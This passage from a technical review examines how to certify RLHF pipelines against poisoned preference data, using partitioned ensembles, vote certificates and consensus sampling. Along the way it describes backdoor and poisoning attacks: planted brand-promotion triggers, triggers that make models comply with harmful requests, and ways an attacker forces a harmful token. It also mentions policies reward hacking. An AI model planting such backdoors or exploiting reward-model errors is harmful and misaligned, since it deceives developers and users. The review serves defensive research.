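The choice of A is certified against one corrupt member, because one member can't push A's median below 2.2 or any other response's median above 1.8. It isn't certified against two. The developer could instead have each member vote for the response it scores highest, but with 32 candidates the votes may be too scattered to give any response much of a lead.

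Among 32 candidates, the best two will often be too close to certify a winner, but that may not matter if both are good. A harmful response can't win if its highest possible median is below the lowest possible median of at least one other candidate. If C were harmful, A alone would keep C from winning when one ensemble member is corrupt, even if a fourth response were nearly tied with A. This condition certifies validity (no attack within the budget can produce that particular harmful output), while the stricter condition certifies stability (no such attack can change the output at all).

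Both certificates assume that the attack does not change the list of candidates. If the policy was trained on the poisoned comparisons, every candidate may already contain the planted behavior.

### Keeping the policy's data separate

In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues tested how much it helps to train the reward model on clean data when the policy has been trained on poisoned data. They first poisoned both, fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter policy on the preferred responses and training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. In one combination, the share of responses that mentioned Coca-Cola favorably rose from 8% after fine-tuning to 56%, 97% and almost 100% over three rounds of best-of-n training.

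A clean reward model then ranked the poisoned policy's responses again. After the initial fine-tuning and the first round, it seldom chose a response that mentioned the target, although some candidates did. In later rounds, when most candidates mentioned the target, it chose such responses too. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least using different data sources for the reward model and the policy.

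The experiment probably understates the benefit, because nobody retrained the policy on the clean model's choices, so the later candidates still came from a policy that the poisoned reward model had steered. But a clean reward model may not reject planted text. On the Reddit dataset, it scored the planted reply above the original preferred one 65% of the time, compared with 22% on HH-RLHF. A language model wrote the planted replies, so they may have been more polished than the typical Reddit answer.

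Sanderson and colleagues ran a stronger test with full retraining in June 2026. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning made models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training afterward, with either DPO or PPO, reduced that rate to nearly zero for every model they tried, but the behavior was only dormant. When they also flipped 5% of the reward model's comparisons, which had almost no effect alone, the attack worked on the larger models but not on the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

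In that attack, both datasets contained the same trigger. When two independent attackers used different triggers before PPO, the triggers had little or no effect. Separate sources therefore help most if no single attacker can reach both. A round of DPO on clean data between fine-tuning and PPO also suppressed the planted behavior so well that the poisoned reward model couldn't restore it. Training on the trusted, vote-labeled pairs before reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

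### Reinforcement learning against the median

In reinforcement learning, the policy shifts toward responses with high median scores, in effect searching for them. Corrupt ensemble members make bad responses with high medians easier to find. With 21 members, a bad response gets a high median if eleven score it highly. If three corrupt members always do, only eight of the 18 honest members have to be wrong.

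Suppose each honest member wrongly gives a high score to 10% of bad responses, independently of the others. Without corrupt members, about one bad response in 740,000 gets a high median score. With three corrupt members, about one in 5,800 does. Among 3.7 million bad responses, this raises the number with a high median from five to about 650, and training then makes the policy write more responses like those. Real reward models share a base model and many of its mistakes, so both rates would probably be higher.

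The honest members also become less reliable as the policy changes. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses during training. Under a standard method, it fell toward 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. If 21 members guessed independently at random, the average vote margin would be only about 3.7, enough to withstand one corrupt member. Large margins at the start of training are therefore weak evidence of large margins at the end.

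The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, gives some theoretical protection. Suppose the attack moves no response's median by more than $\Delta$. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the attack changes the exponential by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ and the normalizing constant by at most the same factor. For the optimal policies with and without the attack,

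$$\frac{\pi_{\text{attacked}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{2\Delta/\beta}.$$

If $\Delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, no response becomes more than about 7.4 times as likely. This would guarantee a limit on the policy's change, but only if training reaches the exact optimum and $\Delta$ holds for every possible response. The bound quickly becomes useless as honest members disagree more. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta$ still 0.1, the factor is about 485 million.

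Using trusted prompts in reinforcement learning may help. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the prompts from the poisoned comparisons, triggers included, would be reused at that stage. With trusted prompts, the developer never rewards the policy for its answers to the trigger, though this doesn't help against attacks without one. Training for less time may also help, since poisoning 3% of the data failed with one pass of PPO but succeeded with two.

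A developer could also apply the margin filter to each update. Ono and colleagues argue that an update's direction matters most, meaning whether it makes a response more or less likely. The direction depends on whether the response's score is above or below the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. They calculate how far the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the direction, then reduce or even reverse the updates that are easiest to flip. On one summarization task, this raised the trained policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%. Their calculation covers small changes to one model's weights, but poisoning a shard may change an ensemble member completely. Each member could instead vote on the update's direction, and the developer could skip updates with a margin below $2k+1$. The remaining updates would all go in the direction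 the clean ensemble would choose for the same responses. The attacker could still influence which updates the developer skips, so this wouldn't certify the policy either.

### The closest published guarantees

No published work appears to certify a single policy trained on the verdicts or scores of a partitioned ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker certify a vote among several policies, all of which have to run to answer a prompt.

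The nearest result is for offline reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds noise during training to make the policy differentially private. If the total reward lies between 0 and $b$, and the clean policy earns $J$ on average, the poisoned policy earns at least

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta),$$

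where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ now apply to the whole attack. In tests, the method guaranteed at least half of the clean performance with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. It also covers random environments and continuous actions, which COPA can't handle.

A similar bound for a language model would be useful against attacks that make it worse in general, but would do little against a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt out of 10,000, giving the worst possible answer to every prompt that contains it lowers the average reward by at most 0.01% of its range.

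## Training separate policies and voting on what they write

A developer who wants a guarantee about the text itself can train a complete policy on each shard and let the policies vote on what to write. One answer can take hundreds of votes, and each vote depends on the earlier ones. Researchers first dealt with such chains of votes in game-playing policies.

### COPA: a vote at every step of a game

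COPA sorts logged episodes into shards by hash and trains one policy on each shard. At every step of a new game, all the policies see the same state and vote on the next action. Wu and colleagues tried three ways of counting these votes:

- The per-state rule counts only the votes on the current state. An action then withstands about half the vote margin, as in any other vote.
- The fixed-window rule adds up the votes from the last $W$ states. It is meant for moments when the policies disagree and a mistake is costly, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in the game Breakout. If the best action seldom changes from one step to the next, votes from the calmer steps before can widen the margin.
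- The dynamic-window rule tries every window up to a maximum length and uses the one with the largest average margin.

A window also gives each corrupt policy more votes. Suppose a policy cast $a$ of its $W$ votes for the winning action and $b$ for a rival. Corrupting it can shrink the winner's lead over that rival by $W + a - b$. To find how many policies can be corrupted without the rival overtaking the winner, the developer adds up these reductions, largest first, and counts how many can be included before the total exceeds the lead.

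In one of the paper's examples, six policies choose between two actions. On the latest state they split three to three and the tie-breaking rule picks action 1, so a single corrupt policy can change the result. Over the last seven states, action 1 leads by 36 votes to 6. Each corrupt policy can shrink that lead of 30 by at most 14, so action 1 still wins if two policies are corrupt. The dynamic rule uses all eight recorded states but withstands only one corrupt policy, because an attacker who controls two can make the margin for action 2 on the latest state so large that the rule shrinks its window to that state alone.

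COPA can guarantee that no attack within the budget changes the action at a particular state. It also gives a lower bound on the total reward for a whole game. To compute this bound, COPA works out which actions an attacker could force at each state, follows every resulting branch and takes the lowest reward it finds. This assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. With the per-state rule, COPA can compute the set of forceable actions exactly. With a fixed window, Wu and colleagues prove that computing this set is NP-complete, so they use a larger set that is sure to contain every forceable action.

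They tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulator called Highway. The table shows results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack and, in parentheses, the average number of episodes that could be added or removed without changing an action.

| | One policy, all data | Per state | Fixed window of 4 | Dynamic window |
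|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 (16.8) | 11.7 (17.2) | 11.9 (16.9) |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 (2.1) | 15.0 (1.9) | 45.0 (1.6) |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 (7.2) | 13.4 (6.3) | 22.5 (6.3) |

The windows helped a little on Freeway, where the player mostly keeps moving forward. On the other two tasks they lowered both the reward and the guarantee. In Highway, the per-state policy changed its action in 56% of steps and the fixed-window policy in only 26%, so the window probably kept the second policy from reacting to traffic. Even on Freeway, the best-protected action withstood changes to only about 0.02% of the 121,892 logged episodes. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that, outside partitioning, most earlier guarantees against general poisoning in this field were theoretical results for simplified settings.

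Text generation meets COPA's assumption about the environment, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. But the windows would be useless, since the right next token is rarely the same as the last one. Following every branch is also impractical, because the branches multiply with every uncertified token.

### Why one changed token affects every later vote

An ensemble of policies generates text one token at a time. Each policy votes for the next token based on the prompt and the text so far, and the ensemble adds the winning token to the text.

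Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a laboratory instruction that begins "Add 2.3g of CuSO4". If an attack changes the first token to "Pipette", every member has to continue from that word, including the members trained on clean shards. The vote margins measured after "Add" no longer apply. An attacker who can change one early token may change the whole answer without winning another vote.

Certificates can still cover the beginning of an answer. If no attack within the budget can change the first token, the members always read the same text before the second vote, so the certificate for the second token is also valid, and so on. An opening passage withstands only as many changed members as its weakest token does. Suppose the first six tokens individually withstand 9, 7, 6, 2, 9 and 9 changed members. The first three tokens together withstand six changed members, but the whole passage withstands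 only two. If an attacker can change three members, the guarantee ends after the third token, however large the later margins are.

This stability guarantee is stricter than most developers need. If an attack changes "You should clean the surface" to "To clean the surface, you should", nobody is harmed, but it counts as a failure under the certificate from the first token on.

### Changing the answer and producing a harmful one

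Validity, which rules out only one specified harmful output, is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 members vote on the next token, with nine for A, eight for B and three for a harmful token H. One corrupt member can change the output by switching from A to B. To produce H, the attacker has to bring both A and B below it. If H loses ties, the cheapest attack goes like this:

| Members changed | A | B | H |
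|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The attacker needs five members, so the vote is valid against four even though it isn't stable against one. Four would be enough if H won ties. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes how many members the attacker needs. It takes each vote from whichever rival is ahead, because taking one from any other rival wouldn't lower the leader's count.

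COPA's formula for forceable actions already answers the same question for a single vote. With $k$ corrupt members, H can reach at most $n_H + k$ votes. The attacker then has to take enough votes from every rival $c$ that still has too many, which is possible exactly when

$$\sum_{c \ne H} \max\{n_c + t_c - n_H - k,\; 0\} \;\le\; k,$$

where $t_c$ is 1 if $c$ wins a tie with H and 0 otherwise. For $k=4$ the sum is $3 + 2 = 5$, which is too much. For $k=5$ it is $2 + 1 = 3$, so the attack works.

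Developers who use Targeted Partition Aggregation should check the code against this formula, because the algorithm as printed starts its running total at the number of votes H already has and never subtracts that number. For this vote, it returns seven. The error makes no difference when H starts with no votes, but it can be serious when H is popular. If 15 of the 20 members already vote for H, the printed algorithm returns 15, even though the attacker doesn't have to change anything.

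Validity still requires some agreement among the members. If all 20 chose different tokens, two corrupt members voting together could outvote each of them and produce any token.

To certify that the ensemble won't write a harmful phrase, such as "mix bleach with ammonia", the developer works out, for each token in the phrase, how many members an attacker would need to force that token when the members are given the text before it. Because the developer fixes that text in advance, this avoids the problem of changing text. Ghitu and Wicker take the smallest of these numbers. This is safe but more pessimistic than necessary, since an attacker has to win the vote on every token and so needs enough members to win the hardest one.

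More seriously, the certificate covers only the exact wording. An ensemble that provably can't write "mix bleach with ammonia" might still write "combine ammonia and bleach". The developer can check a list of phrasings, but no list will contain every way of giving dangerous advice.

### Voting on whole phrases

When the members vote on every token, each must wait for all the others before it can continue. Ghitu and Wicker also let each member write several tokens on its own before the ensemble votes once on the complete phrases. The ensemble adds the winning phrase to the text, and the members write the next one. Each distinct phrase is one option in the vote, so the same certificates apply.

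Longer phrases spread the votes over more candidates. Suppose 12 members begin with "You should clean the surface" and 8 with "You should wipe the surface". In a token-by-token vote, the members agree on the first two tokens and disagree only on the third. In a vote on five-word phrases, they split 12 to 8 from the start, and the winning phrase withstands only one changed member under the $2k+1$ rule. With 100-token phrases, every member might write something slightly different. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens as a compromise.

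### Results for policies tuned with DPO

To test the method on preference data, Ghitu and Wicker used DPO to tune three small language models, OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, on each of their 20 HH-RLHF shards. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Each member of an ensemble trained for 250 steps, so all 20 together used as many steps as a single model that trained on all the data for 5,000 steps.

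The next table gives the stability results for a plain token-by-token vote. The length is the average number of tokens, counted from the start of an answer, that no attack within the budget could change.

| Model | First token stable, $k=1$ | First token stable, $k=9$ | Stable length, $k=1$ | Stable length, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
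| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

With a run-off, the stable length rose to about eight tokens at $k=1$ but was still only about one token at $k=9$. Eight tokens, roughly half a sentence, may cover the choice between "Sorry, I can't" and "Sure, here is", which decides the outcome of many attacks. But most of the answer has no stability guarantee, even against one bad comparison.

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker used the response in each pair that they considered helpful but unsafe as the harmful text. They assumed the ensemble had already written the beginning of this text, and they calculated whether an attacker could force the next token. Here the length is the average distance into the harmful text before an attacker could force the next token.

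| Model | Harmful first token blocked, $k=1$ | Harmful first token blocked, $k=9$ | Length, $k=1$ | Length, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 100% | 54.8% | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 100% | 26.2% | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100% | 38.6% | 25.4 | 8.6 |

These numbers are much better than those for stability, as expected, but a score of exactly 100% for all three models is surprising. It would mean that no unsafe response began with a token the ensemble would have chosen, or nearly chosen, anyway, yet many answers of every kind begin with "I" or "You". The error in the printed algorithm would produce this pattern, because the algorithm treats a harmful token that is already winning as well protected. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the validity results are too high, and only rerunning them or checking the code could show by how much.

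### Certifying several prompts together

Ghitu and Wicker's multi-turn certificate relies on the same ensemble members staying corrupt for every prompt. If a user doubts a dangerous answer and asks "Are you sure?", the attack fails unless the ensemble gives a harmful answer again. The corrupt members that swung the first vote may not be the ones needed to swing the second.

The certificate comes from an optimization program that finds which members an attacker could corrupt, within the budget, to force the harmful output on the most prompts. For each prompt, the program first calculates the vote gap between the harmful option and its leading rivals. Corrupting a member that votes for one of those rivals closes the gap by two votes, corrupting one that votes for some other option closes it by one, and corrupting one that already votes for the harmful option doesn't change it. If the best attack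 succeeds on 10 of 100 prompts, at least 90 remain safe under any attack within the budget.

The program as printed doesn't match this description or its own proof. For each member and prompt, it sets the number of bad items needed to change the vote. It uses $K+1$, one more than the total budget $K$, for members that the attacker can't usefully change. But the printed formula gives $K+1$ to the members that do *not* vote for the harmful option and 1 to those that do, so the attacker can change only members that already vote for the harmful option. The proof in the appendix correctly treats those members as the ones the attacker can't usefully change.

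The theorem also appears to invert the program's result. The program maximizes the share of prompts on which the attack succeeds, but the theorem treats this maximum as the share that stays safe. The guaranteed share should be one minus the maximum, which is 90% rather than 10% in the example with 100 prompts. The program for stability contains the same two errors. Both are easy to correct, and the idea behind the certificate is sound.

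At $k=9$, the multi-turn certificate raised the share of blocked harmful first tokens to 99.0% for OLMo, 95.5% for Gemma and 92.6% for Qwen, and the average length to more than 21 tokens for each model. These shares are hard to accept because they conflict with the single-prompt results. For Gemma, the single-prompt method couldn't certify about 34% of the first tokens at $k=7$, so seven well-chosen corrupt members could force the harmful token on each of those prompts.

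If the attacker corrupts nine of the 20 members at random, all nine vote for the harmful token, and a rival token needs at least nine of the 11 clean votes to match it. For any prompt that seven chosen members could flip, nine random ones succeed more than half the time. A random choice of nine therefore flips more than 17% of Gemma's prompts at once on average, and the best choice flips at least as many. The true guarantee can't be higher than about 83%, compared with the reported 95.5%. The same calculation gives limits of about 91% for OLMo and 86% for Qwen. A program with the printed error could produce such high figures, because an attacker who could change only members that already vote for the harmful token would look nearly powerless. The multi-turn stability results are more believable, with gains of only a few percentage points on most first tokens.

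The name "multi-turn" is also misleading, because the method fits many users asking unrelated questions better than one user in a long conversation. The program assumes that the prompts are fixed, and the experiments used batches of 100 separate ones. In a conversation, the user's second message and the text the members read both depend on the first answer. If the attacker changes that answer, the votes calculated for the second turn no longer apply.

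### Certifying which tool an agent calls

Validity is easier to define when the harmful outputs form a short list. For example, an AI agent that manages someone's money may have to choose between a tool that shows a balance and one that transfers funds. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate one-billion-parameter model on each. They used ordinary fine-tuning on correct tool calls, without preference comparisons. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's own choice as harmful.

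The median certified radius, meaning the number of changes an attacker needs, was 249. The theoretical maximum is 250, so in at least half of the test cases nearly all 500 members agreed. Training only the last three layers of each model lowered the median to 163.

A radius of 249 on 50,000 examples is far larger than any in the DPO tests, but it doesn't show that the members learned much from their shards. They all started from the same model, which could already follow instructions and chose the right tool in 40% of cases without this training. The certificates also cover wrong choices, and the ensemble chose the right tool only 67% of the time. The radius would be more informative if it were measured only on cases that the ensemble got right and the starting model got wrong.

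Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. Their evidence is weak, because the two experiments also differed in the task, the models, the number of shards and the range of possible outputs. Choosing one of 150 tools leaves much less room for disagreement than writing a free-text answer.

### Boilerplate answers can raise the certificate

In the phrase-voting tests with five-token phrases, the later phrases of an answer were often more stable than the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker read the answers and found that the members tended to produce stock sentences, such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information." Once an answer has begun that way, almost every member finishes it in the same words.

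They add that the effect grows when each shard contains less data. A developer who uses more shards may therefore get larger certificates partly because the members have learned less.

A stock refusal is a good answer to a dangerous request, and a guarantee that poisoning can't change it is useful. But the same refusal is a failure when the question is about a child's fever, and the certificate doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer should therefore report certificates separately for harmless requests, along with the share of answers that are refusals. Running the starting model on the same prompts would also help, by showing which of the certified answers it already gives.

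### Consensus sampling

Counting votes treats two answers as completely different even if every member gives both a high probability. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use the members' probabilities instead. Their method returns a response only if enough members could plausibly have written it, and otherwise gives no answer.

Suppose there are $m$ members, at least $g$ of them are safe, and $p_i(y)$ is the probability that member $i$ writes response $y$. The developer doesn't need to know which members are safe. In each round, the method picks a member at random and has it write a complete response. Every member then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same thing. With these probabilities sorted from lowest to highest as $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(m)}(y)$, the method accepts the response with probability

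$$\frac{\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y)}.$$

If it rejects the response, it tries again. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

Suppose an ensemble has two safe members and one corrupt member. The corrupt member writes a planted response and gives it a probability of 0.9, while each safe member gives it 0.001. The method divides the average of the two lowest probabilities, 0.001, by the average of all three, about 0.3, so it accepts the response only 0.3% of the time. If the safe members instead give a response probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and the corrupt member gives it 0, the method accepts it 50% of the time.

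The proof is short. The chance of returning $y$ in one round is the chance of drawing it, which is the average of all $m$ probabilities, times the chance of accepting it. The average cancels, leaving the mean of the $g$ lowest probabilities. That can't exceed the mean over the safe members, whichever ones they are. Adding this up over any set $U$ of unsafe responses and over $R$ rounds gives

$$\Pr[\text{the answer is in } U] \;\le\; R \cdot \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i \text{ safe}} p_i(U).$$

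If $R = 10$ and each safe member gives an unsafe answer once in a million times, the ensemble does so at most once in 100,000. Kalai and colleagues also show that corrupt members have no more influence than someone who reads $R$ responses from safe members and either picks one or forces an abstention.

This works for every set of unsafe responses at once, so the developer doesn't have to list harmful phrases. It can also be combined with splitting the data. If at most $k$ bad comparisons each corrupt one member, at least $m-k$ members are clean, and the developer can set $g = m-k$. But a clean member isn't necessarily safe. Poison in the shared starting model, or a jailbreak that works on every member, raises the risk on both sides of the inequality. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so an attacker can increase the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer by asking many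 times.

The drawback is that the method may abstain, with a probability of exactly $(1-Z)^R$ over $R$ rounds. To calculate $Z$, take the mean of the $g$ lowest probabilities that members give each response, then add these means over all responses. To limit the chance of abstaining, the safe members must be a majority and overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to the same responses. With three members, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$. The developer would need 44 rounds to bring this limit below 1%, and the limit on risk would then be 44 times the safe members' average risk.

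Larger ensembles make this harder. With 20 members and a budget of nine, the limit on abstention depends on the overlap among ten of the clean members. Even if that overlap were 20%, bringing the limit below 1% would take about 250 rounds. For long answers, the overlap may be almost zero because small differences in wording add up. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, whose copyright-protection method also combined models trained on disjoint data. Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Consensus sampling therefore seems better suited to short answers, such as a yes or no or the name of a tool.

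In a deliberately easy language-model test of consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues used a model that generates images from tokens. Two sources were ordinary, and a third secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. But both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, whereas separately trained policies would not.

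### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, try to remove the abstentions. Their Reliable Consensus Sampling works the same way for the first $R$ rounds but saves every rejected response. If it rejects them all, it keeps up to $g$ of them, choosing those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one it keeps, it adds up the $m-g$ highest probabilities that members assign to that response, and it returns the response with the largest sum. The method assumes that fewer than half of the members are unsafe.

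The risk is at most the limit for consensus sampling plus $(1-Z)^R$, which bounds the chance of reaching this last step. Cui and colleagues treat the extra term as negligible. That is true only if the members overlap enough, in which case ordinary consensus sampling would rarely abstain either.

When members' responses rarely overlap, the last step can favor the attacker. Suppose one of three members is corrupt and always writes the same harmful response, while the two safe members write long answers that almost never overlap. With two rounds, consensus sampling would nearly always abstain. The new method instead saves both rejected responses and returns the one with the highest probability under any single member. This is the harmful response whenever the corrupt member was drawn at least once, which happens 56% of the time. Picking a member at random would return the harmful response 33%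 of the time.

The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* simulated unsafe members by altering the probabilities of real models. They measured how often the final answer came from a safe member, not whether the answer itself was safe.

| Unsafe members | Method | Answer from a safe member | Answer from an unsafe member | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
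| Fewer than half | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The rise from 20% to 83%, which Cui and colleagues describe as an improvement in safety, is a large improvement in usefulness, but the share of answers from unsafe members also doubled. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a planted answer is than no answer. A developer who must always give users an answer could instead keep the original method and, when it abstains, return a response from a policy that never trained on the comparisons. That response might be less helpful, but planted comparisons could not have influenced it.

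## What tests with corrupted data show

No certificate for a 20-member ensemble covers more than nine bad comparisons, while published attacks on preference data often use hundreds or thousands. Only experiments can show whether an ensemble withstands attacks of that size. Most experiments with ensembles have flipped labels at random, which is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

### Ensembles whose members share all the data

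The members of an ordinary ensemble all see the same poison and differ only by chance, for example in their random seeds. Member $i$'s score for a response is then roughly

$$r_i = r + b + e_i,$$

where $r$ is the score that clean data would have produced, $b$ is the shift that the bad comparisons cause in every member, and $e_i$ is a chance error that differs between members. Averaging $m$ members with independent chance errors divides the variance of those errors by $m$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. The median and the minimum don't remove $b$ either, since every score contains it.

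Random flips affect both $b$ and $e_i$. All members see the same wrong labels, but how much each one memorizes them depends partly on its seed, so combining members can help somewhat. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. When responses are selected too aggressively by one reward model's score, their true quality eventually falls while the score keeps rising. Cautious rules, such as taking the minimum score across members, nearly eliminated this decline in best-of-n selection, with and without the flipped labels.

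In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues (2024) also flipped a quarter of the labels, but they averaged the members' weights instead of their scores. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong training labels than an average of scores did, probably because averaging weights tends to cancel details that only one member memorized. Averaging weights wouldn't cancel a trigger that every member had learned.

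Errors that ensemble members share can defeat the ensemble even when nobody has planted them. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of several sizes and scored the results with a separate reward model. With the smallest members, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the policy's score from 1.50 to 0.04 when the ensemble used the mean, from 1.45 to 0.15 when it used the median, and from 1.59 to 0.24 when it used the mean minus one standard deviation. The policy probably found responses that nearly all the members overrated, so no way of combining their scores could reject them. With the largest members, the same change improved the policy under all three rules.

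Members pretrained separately did slightly better than members that differed only in fine-tuning, scoring 2.65 against 2.56 in one setting with the largest models. A partitioned ensemble usually has a single base model, so its members would share many of these errors. Splitting removes only the part of $b$ that comes from a few bad comparisons.

### Two reward models that screen each other's data

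Another approach is to remove suspicious comparisons during training. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, propose Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. For each batch of comparisons:

1. Both models score all the responses.
2. Each model selects a fixed share of the comparisons, choosing those where it gives the preferred response the largest lead.
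3. Each model trains on the comparisons that the other one selected.

Each model passes on a share of the batch equal to one minus the developer's estimate of the error rate, so 80% if the estimate is 20%. The method also orders the comparisons from easy to hard, which keeps the two models at a similar level. The exchange matters because a model that filters its own data tends to keep whatever agrees with its existing mistakes. In a test on HH-RLHF, filtering by the other model worked better than self-filtering.

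Zhang and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters and flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The table shows accuracy averaged over five combinations of training and test data. Two of the published averages for the ordinary reward model don't match the underlying scores, so the table gives corrected figures.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary reward model | Collaborative Reward Modeling | Gain in points |
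|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 76.9% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 67.8% | 74.2% | 6.4 |
| 40% | 62.8% | 68.2% | 5.4 |

Most of the method's gain appeared even without flipped labels. This may be because the original datasets contain many errors, or because dropping difficult comparisons makes training easier. With 20% of labels flipped, the method held up better, losing 2.7 points while the ordinary model lost 4.7. With 40% flipped, the difference was small: the method lost 8.7 points and the ordinary model 9.7.

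The paper mentions malicious attacks as a possible source of wrong labels, but its tests did not include an attacker. The filter works because a randomly flipped label usually contradicts what the models have learned from the other comparisons. An attacker can avoid this contradiction, for example by planting a good answer that also mentions a brand. The "better" label then looks correct, and both models would probably pass the comparison on. The filter may also discard honest judgments from people with unusual preferences.

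The method also offers no certificate. Both models receive every batch, so one bad comparison can influence both, directly or by changing which other comparisons they exchange. The benefits appear mainly when errors are common. If an attacker plants 0.1% of the data, a filter that discards 20% can remove all the planted comparisons, but only if it can identify them.

COBRA, which Haider and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, targets malicious feedback rather than random errors. It bases the reward on a consensus among reward models. In principle, such a consensus protects the policy only while most of the models haven't learned the planted behavior, so how the bad feedback is distributed across their training data matters as much as the rule for combining their outputs.

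### Accuracy is a poor alarm

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. This measure responds surprisingly little to random flips. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are then flipped at random. The share of labels that favor A becomes

$$p' = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

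As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, most labels still favor the response that most people prefer. With enough data, the reward model still ranks A and B correctly, and its accuracy on clean comparisons doesn't change. But the gap between their scores shrinks. If 80% of people prefer A, the Bradley-Terry gap is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. After 20% of the labels are flipped, 68% favor A and the gap falls to 0.75.

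*Aligning to Illusions* measured the effect of flipped labels on reward-model accuracy in 2026, using the full HH-RLHF dataset, with 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Flipping 20% lowered it by 2.5 points and flipping 30% by 4.5, although either is more than enough to halve this model's average score gap. At 50%, when the labels carry no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance.

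The losses look larger when compared with this maximum. A model that starts 17.4 points above chance and loses 4.5 has lost about a quarter of its advantage. With 10% of the preferences flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which would hardly worry a developer, but the model gave a different verdict from the clean model on 11.3% of the test comparisons. About 6.1% must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so most of the changes canceled out. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between training runs, which also makes them hard to interpret as a sign of poisoning.

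The reward model's own scores are no better as a warning. In a best-of-n test with 200 prompts and up to 64 candidates per prompt, a reward model trained with half its labels flipped selected responses that the clean model rated no higher than random selections. Yet the scores it gave its selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew, just as a useful model's would. It relied partly on response length, which had a rank correlation of 0.39 with its scores.

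Comparing a model directly with one known to be clean would reveal far more. When *Aligning to Illusions* compared individual models this way, a standard statistical test detected 10% flips in 64% of cases and 20% flips in every case. Few developers have a model they know is clean, and splitting suspect data into shards doesn't produce one, since every shard may contain some poison.

#### Flips chosen by an attacker

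Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many are wrong. In the same experiments, flipping the labels on the 30% of comparisons whose responses were hardest to tell apart changed 40% of the model's verdicts, while flipping the easiest 30% changed 23%. These tests also didn't include an attacker with a particular goal.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested attacks with this goal in *SAFER*. They used patterns inside a trained reward model to estimate which comparisons taught it most about safety, then flipped the labels on those comparisons and trained a new model. The next table compares these targeted flips with random ones for a one-billion-parameter model. Both scores are percentages from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models.

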